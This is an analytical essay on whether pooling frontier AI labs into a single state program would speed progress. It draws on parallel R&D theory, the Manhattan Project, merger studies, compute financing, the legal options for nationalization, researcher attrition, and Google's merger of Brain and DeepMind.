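In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, thought the service planned new weapons in too much detail before it knew what would work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended starting several competing projects and dropping the weaker ones as test results came in. He recommended this when the Air Force wanted a large advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

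Nelson worked through an example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of turning out to be a good design. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs $100 million and takes 50 months. With n prototypes:

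expected cost = 10n + 50 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 100 × 0.6ⁿ (in millions of dollars)

expected time = 20 + 20 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) + 50 × 0.6ⁿ (in months)

| Prototypes built at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | 64% | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | 78% | $91 million | 46 months |
| 4 | 87% | $96 million | 44 months |
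| 5 | 92% | $104 million | 42 months |

The second prototype saves both time and money. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. The fifth costs over $7 million more and saves only a month and a half.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds up to three prototypes in turn and stops at the first good one, the expected cost falls to about $80 million, but the expected time rises to 66 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to finish sooner by spending more, and it makes more sense the more valuable the result is.

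Early AI research meets Nelson's conditions fairly well, because a small trial of a new method uses far less compute than a final run. Large trials don't meet them, because a trial big enough to prepare for a record run could occupy a fifth of the pooled fleet. Even a merged program could run very few of these at once.

### How much five separate attempts are worth

If N programs each have a chance p of solving a problem, and their chances are independent, Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, gives the chance that at least one succeeds as:

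1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose five labs are looking for a better way to train models and each has a 20 percent chance of finding one this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

Treating the labs as independent is too optimistic if they read the same papers and hire each other's researchers. A simple model is that, with probability r, all five pursue the same idea and succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two labs' outcomes is then r, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × r + 0.67 × (1 − r).

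| Correlation between labs | Chance that at least one of five succeeds | How much likelier to succeed than one lab a merged program must be to match this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 3.4 times |
| 0.25 | 55% | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 44% | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | 32% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 20% | Equally likely |

A merged program with five times the compute of each lab could reach a 67 percent chance of at least one success by running five independent attempts of its own, each with a 20 percent chance. If it put all its compute into one idea, the extra compute would have to raise that idea's chance of success from 20 to 67 percent to do as well. That might happen if the idea only needed more experiments, but not if the idea was wrong.

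A merged program could also apply a discovery across all its compute immediately. When one of five rival labs makes a discovery, the others may need months to copy it.

But attempts inside one organization are probably more alike than attempts by separate labs. Scherer observed in 1966 that teams in the same organization tend to keep to "a fairly narrow conceptual line" that their leaders favor. The size of this effect matters a lot. In the example, a merged program whose five teams had a correlation of 0.75 would succeed 32 percent of the time, less often than separate labs with a correlation of 0.5.

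### How the Manhattan Project ran rival methods

The Manhattan Project had one owner but pursued several approaches. An atomic bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. According to the US Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a May 1942 review found no front runner among three ways of separating uranium and the reactor route, and recommended pushing all of them toward production. Scherer counts five approaches, each expected to cost about $100 million.

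The project pursued several methods at once to save time. James Conant, one of its scientific leaders, wrote in a letter that the methods looked equally promising but could easily differ by six months or a year because of unforeseeable delays. Discarding some of them, he wrote, might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

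The project then narrowed its choices, as Nelson would later recommend. General Leslie Groves took charge in September and soon dropped the centrifuge, one of the methods for separating uranium. On December 28, President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office.

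Central control became very useful in 1944, when both routes were in trouble. The separation plants weren't enriching uranium enough, and the Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium from the reactors was too unstable for its preferred bomb design, which fired one piece of material into another like a gun. A small group had been working on a backup that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized the whole laboratory around it in two weeks. Rival companies would have found this much harder, since the company with the failing design would have had to give its staff to the company with the better one.

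The uranium plants had also started as competitors. Groves and Oppenheimer realized they could connect the plants so that slightly enriched uranium from one fed the next. By April 1945, the best sequence used three different methods. Lenfle argues that the usual theory of parallel research, in which managers pick one winner, leaves out this possibility. A merged AI program could similarly combine two labs' partial successes at a stage when rival labs would still be keeping theirs secret.

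### Whether one funder would keep unpopular ideas alive

The Manhattan Project's leaders had initially rejected thermal diffusion, the first of the three connected methods, as less promising. The method survived because the Navy was separately funding the physicist Philip Abelson's work on it. When Oppenheimer suggested using it in June 1944, Groves could copy the Navy's experimental plant and gave the builders 90 days to do so.

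The US missile programs offer a similar case. Scherer calls the Air Force's early preference for heat sinks a "glaring example" of an organization's narrow thinking. A heat sink is a heavy piece of metal that absorbs the heat when a warhead re-enters the atmosphere. The Army, which had its own missile program, worked on coatings that burn away and carry the heat with them. The Air Force later switched to such coatings.

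Both alternatives had government funding, so state control doesn't necessarily eliminate unpopular ideas. The important thing was that someone with a separate budget could disagree. A merged AI program could try to preserve this by giving two or three research directors their own chips and letting them ignore each other's advice. That would give up some of the benefit of pooling, because no director could use all the chips without the others' consent.

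A single funder can also protect a long shot. Los Alamos kept a small group on the hydrogen bomb throughout the war, although Oppenheimer knew the bomb couldn't be ready in time. No company looking for quick profits would have done that. But the group survived partly because the physicist Edward Teller was obsessed with the idea, and one scientist's obsession isn't a dependable way to choose research.

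Governments can also have the opposite problem and continue a large project after the evidence has turned against it. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, criticized the "crash program" mentality in government support for making liquid fuel from coal. They argued that officials should fund projects in stages as they learn more, instead of committing all the money at the start. If the leaders of a state AI program had promised Congress one enormous training run, they might find it politically difficult to report halfway through that a smaller run with a new method would work better.

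### What economists have found about rivalry

Competing labs have different owners as well as different ideas, and economists have long disagreed about whether rivalry between owners helps innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued that a firm with little competition can keep more of the profit from an invention, so it has more reason to pay for research. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that such a firm also has less to gain, because its new product would partly replace one that already makes money. A firm in a competitive market earns little unless it innovates to get ahead.

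The two effects may dominate at different levels of competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied patents from 311 firms on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, with lower margins meaning more competition. Patenting rose with competition until profits were about 5 percent of sales, near the middle of the data, then fell as competition increased further.

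In one theory, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how close the competitors are. When firms have similar technology, fierce competition cuts their profits and gives them a strong reason to pull ahead. A firm far behind has less reason to innovate, because competition reduces the profit it could make by catching up. Leading AI labs have very similar models, so on this theory rivalry should make them innovate faster.

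The finding has held up only partly. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, used data on American manufacturers and found that more competition went with slightly less innovation. Hashmi suggests the results differed because British firms were technologically closer to each other. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalyzed the British data with a different statistical model and again found an upside-down U, but only because the model assumed the curve had the same shape in every industry. Gelman also doubts that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition. Profit margins are an especially poor measure for AI labs, which have deliberately spent more than they earn.

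Studies of mergers are more relevant, and their results are mostly bad for pooling. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), a review for the European Commission, concludes that the vast majority of studies find large falls in innovation after competitors merge. The falls tend to be largest when, as in frontier AI, the industry does a lot of research, it already has few firms, and the merging firms use similar technology.

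*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merged European drug companies with similar ones that hadn't merged. Within four years of a merger, patenting fell by more than 40 percent at the merged companies and by about 25 percent at their competitors. The decline was concentrated in fields where the companies' research had overlapped, so some of the lost patents may have been duplicates that society didn't need.

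*Mergers, Product Prices, and Innovation* (Bonaimé and Wang, 2022) found that drug mergers led to more innovation in labeling and manufacturing but not to more approvals of new drugs. If AI is similar, a merged program would be better at refining a known training method than at discovering a new one.

The hard drive industry is the closest of these to AI in structure, and the evidence there conflicts. Haucap and Stiebale describe a model by Igami and Uetake in which each additional competitor greatly strengthens the incentive to innovate when there are few firms and has little effect when there are many, so losing a competitor never helps. But Bennato and colleagues found that when the industry went from five firms to three, research spending, patents and new products increased at some firms, with mixed results at others.

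None of these studies covers a merger of a whole industry's leaders under a government that wants speed more than profit. Companies often merge to save money, and cutting research is one way to do it. A state program could keep spending on research, and its staff would still have foreign rivals. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project without any competition at home. The merger studies are good reason to expect some loss of innovation, but a 40 percent fall in drug patents doesn't mean an AI program would be 40 percent slower.

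### When one AI lab changed the others' plans

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had demonstrated a similar system, LaMDA, in May 2021 but had kept it to limited tests. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and combined its two main AI teams in April. Arrow's argument fits this case well, since a chatbot that answers questions could replace some of the searches that earn Google its advertising revenue. If Google had been running the only program, the public might have waited much longer for such a chatbot.

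Reasoning models are a better test of research strategy because they changed how labs train models. OpenAI previewed o1 on September 12, 2024. Google followed with an experimental reasoning model in December, the Chinese lab DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February.

A merged program that ignored reasoning models for a year would have lost about 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or seven months of progress at the rate since o1's release. That is slightly more than the six months of progress that pooling the five labs' compute would gain.

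A merged program might still have found the approach behind o1. OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5, its major investment in pretraining, while it was preparing o1, so a single lab had backed both approaches. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley had published work on letting models use more compute when they answer a question. The other labs also followed o1 quickly, which suggests that several already had some of the necessary techniques.

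Coding tools followed a similar pattern. Anthropic released Claude Code, which lets a model edit and run a programmer's code, as a preview on February 24, 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Google had already announced a coding agent, Jules, in December 2024, so Anthropic wasn't the only lab with the idea. Anthropic's success probably did more to change how much its rivals invested in coding than to show them that such tools were possible.

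In all three cases, the labs that followed had already been working on something similar, and rivalry made them commit to it. With no competitor taking its customers, a merged program might have left the same ideas within one of its teams, as Google did with LaMDA.

The labs also duplicate much of each other's work. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) distinguishes duplication, where several firms pursue the same project, from variety, the share of possible projects that at least one firm pursues. A merger that ended only the duplication would leave variety unchanged.

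Nobody has measured how correlated the labs' research is. The labs use similar designs and quickly copy one another, so a correlation of at least 0.5 is plausible. At 0.5, a merged program would have to be 2.2 times as likely to succeed as a single lab. It could reach that by running three truly independent teams, which would have a 49 percent chance of at least one success.

Rivalry can also delay larger training runs. It was part of the reason OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5. A merged program without competitors could have taken the time to apply the new reasoning methods to a bigger model. It might have completed a record-size run sooner, even if it had been slower to invent those methods.

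### When a single program would be faster

A single program has the clearest advantage when an idea works only at a scale that no one lab can reach. Suppose a method needs three times the compute of any one lab before it shows any benefit. Five separate labs would test it, see no benefit and drop it, while a merged program would have a real chance of making it work. Some improvements, such as the transformer, become more valuable with scale, but labs have usually seen at least a slight benefit in smaller tests.

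A single program also loses less when researchers already know what to do. If each lab has an 80 percent chance of success instead of 20 percent, five independent attempts raise the chance to almost 100 percent, so a merged program needs to be only 1.25 times as likely to succeed as one lab to match them. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. Scherer notes, though, that Polaris tried several ways of steering the rocket's thrust. A larger pretraining run with an established recipe is closer to Polaris than to the Manhattan Project, although its engineers would still face some problems that call for trying several approaches.

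The third condition is that the program discovers its mistakes quickly. A program that tries five ideas in turn, each with a 20 percent chance of success, needs 3.4 trials on average before it succeeds or runs out of ideas. If a trial takes a week, a wrong first choice causes little delay. For a record training run, though, each trial might take three months, including the time to study the results. The 3.4 trials would then take about ten months, roughly the time pooling was supposed to save. Running all five trials at once would be faster, but it would use every chip the program had.

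## Whether state control would cut off the investment that pays for compute

A merger would multiply the leading lab's compute once. After that, the program's compute would grow only as fast as someone bought new chips, and private investors now pay for nearly all of them. If state control scared those investors away, the program could lose its lead within two years. The risk depends mostly on what the government takes and how much it pays the owners.

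### Who pays for compute now

Most of the money for AI data centers passes through the hyperscalers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. That is about 3 percent of US GDP, nearly four times the Apollo program's peak share.

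The hyperscalers' earnings no longer comfortably cover their capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Borrowing has grown as a result. Companies have issued more than $500 billion of AI-related debt this year, according to 中财网's *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026), a Chinese report on a Reuters analysis.

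The labs help pay for compute by renting it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, so its customers covered nearly all of its running costs. New investors pay for much of the expansion. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion by selling shares.

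Labs and cloud companies also commit to buying capacity years ahead, which lets their suppliers borrow and build. Anthropic's commitments were about $895 billion in its November 2 filing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can meet them only if it keeps growing or keeps raising money.

| Source of money | Recent amount | What state control might change |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (four companies) | Owners might lose the use of the chips they buy |
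| Lab revenue | $17 billion in the same quarter (Anthropic) | The program might stop serving customers |
| Sales of shares | $65 billion in May 2026 (Anthropic) | Investors might lose control, or their shares |
| Debt | Over $500 billion in 2026 | Tenants might stop paying rent |
| Purchase commitments | $924 billion (Google), $895 billion (Anthropic) | The state might cancel or renegotiate them |

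These amounts overlap. An investor's money can buy Anthropic shares, then pay Anthropic's rent to Google, and then pay for Google's next chips.

### How easily lenders take fright

Many data center loans depend on a single tenant. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, describes Hyperion, a huge site in Louisiana that Meta is building through a joint venture. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The venture's financing company borrowed about $27 billion, around 90 percent of the project's value, and Meta's rent will help repay the debt.

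For every $1 due to the lenders, the project should have $1.12 available, so an 11 percent shortfall would use up the margin. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but Meta can end them every four years. The site would then go up for sale, and if it sold for less than an agreed minimum, Meta would have to pay the difference. The lenders are relying on Meta's promises as well as the value of the building. If the government took over Meta's AI lab and moved its work elsewhere, the lenders would want to know who would keep those promises.

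The autumn of 2026 gave some idea of how lenders behave when they get nervous. Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell almost 13 percent in one day, the worst in its history, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Bonds fell too. The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026) gives the increase in spreads, the extra interest that lenders demand compared with a safe bond, over three months:

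| Borrower | Median increase in spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Chipmakers | 0.30 |
| Data center projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |

CoreWeave's spreads rose by 5.57 points, which took the yield on its bonds to about 17.5 percent.

Investors were worried that profits would come too slowly, and there is no sign that fear of nationalization played a part. But fear of a state takeover would probably hit the same borrowers first. The richest hyperscalers could carry on for a while, since their lenders hardly reacted in the autumn, but specialist cloud companies and single-site projects could find new loans too expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on both groups for compute.

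### Why investors might hold back

An investor in a data center pays at the start and earns the money back over several years. Suppose a site costs $10 billion to build and will be worth $12 billion to its owner. If there is a 20 percent chance that the government will take it and pay nothing, the expected value is 0.8 × $12 billion, or $9.6 billion, and the investor won't build. If the government would pay $6 billion, the expected value rises to $10.8 billion and the project is worth doing. If it would pay the full $12 billion, the chance of a takeover doesn't change the expected value.

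In 1971, the economist Raymond Vernon described a related problem, the obsolescing bargain. A government offers a mining company good terms to attract it. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't take the mine away, and the government can demand a larger share. AI data centers differ from mines because their servers must be replaced often. Google expects its servers to last six years, so a government that seized them would soon need someone to pay for new ones. That gives it a reason to treat investors well, but officials who believe that one giant training run will settle the race with China may care very little about who pays for chips three years later.

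Research on expropriation generally supports the worry but doesn't establish how large the effect would be here. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found in 2001 that countries with better protection against expropriation were much richer, and argued that the protection was a cause. Critics have questioned their historical data, and comparing countries over centuries is a poor guide to what one takeover would do in the United States. In a 2011 paper, Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found that governments were more likely to seize oil companies when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. AI labs are extremely valuable now, which makes them tempting to seize, but American courts give their owners more protection than many oil companies had.

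Fear of state control could also reduce investment before a merger. If investors expected the merger a year ahead, and the labs' compute grew twofold that year instead of fourfold, the labs would bring half as many chips to the program. The program would then have 1.75 times the compute the leading lab would otherwise have had, instead of 3.5 times.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the amendment doesn't otherwise limit what the government can take, including company shares. The president would probably need approval from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so.

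Full compensation would protect investors, but it would be a very expensive way to get compute. Anthropic's target valuation for its public offering is $1.4 trillion, and most of that would pay shareholders for future profits, since the company owns very few chips. At the price Berg and Ho assumed for an H100, about $45,000, $1.4 trillion would buy 31 million H100e, five times what all five labs together had at the end of 2025. However, chipmakers couldn't deliver that many quickly, and the program would need power for them.

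Porcaro thinks the government could take control for much less. In a company with one class of shares, it could seize 51 percent of them and leave the rest with their owners. At Anthropic it might need only two shares. Under the company's planned structure, a trust would hold one share that appoints a majority of the board, and the founders' company would hold another with 50.1 percent of the vote. Neither share carries a claim on profits. A court would probably put some value on control, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. Porcaro warns that the approach is legally novel and that shareholders would sue.

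Other labs also separate control from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta and has 61 percent of the votes. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI holds 26 percent of the company's stock and appoints its whole board.

A cheap takeover of this kind could hurt investment more than an expensive one. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would still own their shares, but the government could make the company spend its money on a training run that earned them nothing. Those shareholders would have little reason to buy more shares, and other labs' investors would wonder whether the government would take over their companies too. The government might save over a trillion dollars on the purchase but then have to pay for the program's growth itself.

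### How investors reacted in 2026

No study seems to isolate the effect of the year's talk about equity stakes and nationalization on AI investment, but Anthropic's valuation offers a rough check. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion on May 28, a week before President Trump said the government might take stakes in the labs. Its revenue was then running at $47 billion a year. The $1.4 trillion target in November compares with an annual rate of $68 billion, based on third-quarter revenue. Both valuations are a little under 21 times revenue. Nobody has paid the target price, but Anthropic and its bankers evidently didn't think they had to offer a large discount for political risk.

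Investors knew there was some risk. In June, during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over an export control, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." Anthropic's IPO filing warned of political backlash and "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

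The hyperscalers also kept investing, raising their capital spending 22 percent between the second and third quarters. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

This is weak evidence about a real takeover, because the proposal was friendly. Tech Times reports that Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argue that companies accept such stakes because they expect to get back more in favorable policies. An investor could reasonably see a 5 percent stake as a sign that the government would protect OpenAI.

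However, government shareholding is becoming more normal in the US. The federal government now has stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Klaassen describes these stakes as attempts to gain control, unlike the rescues of earlier crises, and sees no plan to sell them.

### How long the lead would last

Suppose the merged program starts with 3.5 times the compute that the leading lab would have had, and then grows more slowly than the lab would have. The lead is gone after:

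years = ln(3.5) ÷ ln(lab's annual growth ÷ program's annual growth)

If the lab would have grown fourfold a year and the program only doubles each year, the lead lasts 1.25 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.8 years. If the program grows threefold a year, the lead lasts about 4.3 years. The other columns use the smaller gains estimated earlier for a merger at the end of 2026 and for a run on Nvidia chips alone.

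| Annual growth without a merger | Annual growth of the program | Years until a 3.5-fold lead is gone | 2.6-fold lead | 1.9-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4-fold | None | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Annual compute growth could fall from fourfold to twofold without any investor pulling out. Even with chips becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the owner of a chip fleet must roughly triple spending every year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3) to keep its compute growing fourfold. Twofold growth still requires spending to rise by about 50 percent a year.

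Even if spending stayed flat, growth would slow almost as quickly. When a fleet has been growing fourfold a year, three quarters of its capacity is less than a year old. A year later, the same spending would buy 1.3 times as much capacity, or 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.98 times the existing fleet, so the fleet would roughly double. The following year it would grow only 1.6-fold. At these rates, the program's 3.5-fold lead would last about 19 months.

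The assumption that private labs would keep growing their compute fourfold a year is probably too optimistic. The hyperscalers have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, which, with better chips, supports compute growth of around 2.2-fold a year in the long run. Epoch AI points out that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require total AI spending to more than double each year, which isn't feasible unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If private compute would have grown more slowly, a merged program could keep its lead for longer.

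A fall in investment would also take time to affect the data centers. Companies would already have ordered most of the chips arriving in the first year after a merger, for buildings already under construction. A program that did its giant run in that year would lose little compute, provided the government kept paying the bills. The risk would be greater for a program that spent its first two years linking sites and doing trial runs.

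### How a government could keep the money coming

The government could promise to buy any capacity that a new data center failed to sell. Nvidia has already agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. A federal guarantee could reassure lenders to many more projects, and it would cost nothing as long as data centers could sell all their capacity. In October, Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had more demand than it could supply. If demand collapsed, taxpayers would have to pay for years of spare capacity, although a program doing very large training runs could use it.

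Cheap borrowing would also help. If the government could borrow at 5 percent, a $100 billion loan would cost $5 billion a year in interest, compared with $17.5 billion at the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. But replacing private investment altogether would mean taking on $1 trillion of AI spending, which would increase the federal deficit, already close to $2 trillion a year, by about half. To keep fourfold growth going, spending would have to reach more than $9 trillion after two years, over a quarter of US GDP, which neither a government nor private investors could pay.

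A better option might be for the state to rent the chips from their owners. At $2 an hour per H100e, renting everything the five labs had at the end of 2025 would cost about $107 billion a year, less than the Manhattan Project's peak spending in today's terms. A 100-day run on a third of those chips would cost around $10 billion. Cloud companies would still own their chips and collect rent on them, so they would still have a reason to build.

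The government would probably also owe something for lost business. During the Second World War, the Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha for several years, and the owner had no other plant from which to serve its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that compensation had to cover the loss of those customers as well as the use of the building. An AI lab whose users left for a competitor during a government training run could make a similar claim. Paying such claims would raise the cost well above $10 billion, but the run would still cost far less than buying the labs.

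Investors' confidence would depend on how much the state paid to use the chips and when it could take them. If officials paid half the market price, or took the chips whenever they liked, owners would expect lower returns and build less, even though they still legally owned the chips.

### Taking over labs after a crash

A government could also wait to take control until investors had left. In August, Schneier and Sanders proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic only if they fail in the financial markets. They think failure is quite possible because a new model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, the best models are similar, which keeps prices low, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Under their proposal, Congress would fund the failed labs alongside its existing research portfolio of about $200 billion a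 year.

If the government bought after a crash, it would avoid much of the risk of deterring investment, because few investors would remain. It could also pay less without treating anyone unfairly. Pooling would save more time after a crash, too. If private compute were growing only 1.5-fold a year, a 3.5-fold jump would be worth about three years of growth, compared with 11 months at fourfold annual growth.

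But new chip orders would have fallen sharply too, and $200 billion is only a fifth of what companies now spend on AI in a year. Even if Congress doubled the federal research budget and spent the increase on AI, it would replace only a small part of the lost investment. And if investors thought the government was waiting to buy the labs cheaply, they might sell sooner, making a crash more likely.

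Anthropic, at least, isn't close to failing. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's first filing that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its long-term commitments are a bigger threat, but they fall due over many years.

Schneier and Sanders want less training, but a government with other aims could use the failed labs' chips for a very large run. The government would have to act fairly quickly, because the servers would be out of date within a few years and there might be no money to replace them.

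## Whether researchers would stay, and what a merger costs in time

A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would get the company's contracts and code, but the researchers could leave, taking knowledge that the lab has never written down. Engineers who have managed a very large training run know which odd patterns in the loss usually come before a failure, and when to go back to a saved copy of the model. A lab's code records the settings that worked but few of the ones that failed. Few people have done this job at the largest scale, so losing a handful of them could delay a record-sized run.

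Some of the knowledge also belongs to teams. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) calls inventors' knowledge "socially complex", meaning it comes from working with particular colleagues. A merger can break up such a team even if most of its members stay.

### How many people leave after an acquisition

The largest study of departures, Kim's *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), uses US Census records to follow 230,000 employees of 3,700 high-tech startups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. It compares them with people of similar age, pay and gender whom the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the year of the acquisition. Within a year of the acquisition, 34 percent of the acquired employees left, compared with 12 percent of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed later.

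Kim's explanation is that acquired employees, unlike ordinary hires, didn't choose their new employer. Acquired employees were about 50 percent more likely to leave in the first year if the buyer was a less entrepreneurial kind of company than their startup. High earners, who can find other jobs most easily, also left at higher rates. Both findings suggest that a state program would have trouble keeping AI researchers. However, the records don't show whether employees quit or were fired, and the average startup in the sample had about 60 acquired employees, far fewer than a frontier lab.

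Drug companies are closer to AI labs in how much they depend on research. Ornaghi and Cassi's *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* uses European patent records to follow inventors through acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. An acquisition raised the share of inventors who moved to another employer by 12 to 19 percentage points, and the share who stopped patenting by 8 to 18 points. The most productive inventors were also more likely to leave. Those who moved produced about 30 percent fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere, so their new employers didn't gain everything the old ones lost.

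Inventors who stayed after their company was acquired each produced nearly one patent fewer. The drop came from those who didn't work with colleagues at the acquiring company, while output fell only slightly among those who did.

By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a lab that lost an extra 22 percent of its research staff, as in the first year in Kim's data, would progress about 13 percent more slowly. By the same formula, a merged program with 3.5 times the leading lab's compute could lose almost two thirds of that lab's researchers, gain nobody from the other four labs, and still progress as fast as the leading lab did before the merger. The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, so it understates the damage if the few people who know how to manage very large training runs are among the first to leave.

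### Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind

Google has already pooled two leading AI labs' staff and compute, partly for the reason supporters of a national project give. Before 2023, its Brain team in California and DeepMind in London trained separate language models. Jeff Dean, then a leader of Google's AI research, told the podcast Latent Space that he had written in a one-page memo that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, later said that even Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

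Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, a note to staff that day, Hassabis (2023) promised greater speed and simpler decisions, and said the leaders had already been coordinating for months.

The reorganization continued after the first Gemini models came out that December. In April 2024, Google moved the remaining teams that built models into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the original merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". Later that year, Google moved the team behind the Gemini chatbot into the lab. The Information described this as correcting a mistake in the merger, which had left Hassabis without control over how AI products reached the public.

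| Date | Months after the merger | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 8 | Google releases the first Gemini models |
| April 2024 | 12 | Remaining model-building teams join the lab |
| November 2025 | 31 | Gemini 3 briefly overtakes rival models |
| June 2026 | 38 | Google misses its date for Gemini 3.5 Pro |
| August 2026 | 40 | Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job, and Dean leaves |
| September 2026 | 41 | Google shows Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners |

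The merger therefore produced a competitive model fairly quickly but took two and a half years to produce a leading one. Nobody knows whether Google would have been faster if it had kept the labs separate. Pichai and Hassabis arranged the merger, so they had reason to praise it, but Dean's account of duplicated work is convincing, and Google did catch up.

Google then fell behind again. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report, draws on interviews with seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development. Four said Google's bureaucracy made it slower than its rivals to release models. Two said limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for coding. Pooling compute hadn't ended the arguments over who should use it. Google's cloud division was also competing with the lab for chips.

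*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out and that poor morale contributed to the delay. Gemini's co-lead Noam Shazeer left in June, as did John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins. Employees interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blamed departures on burnout, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay.

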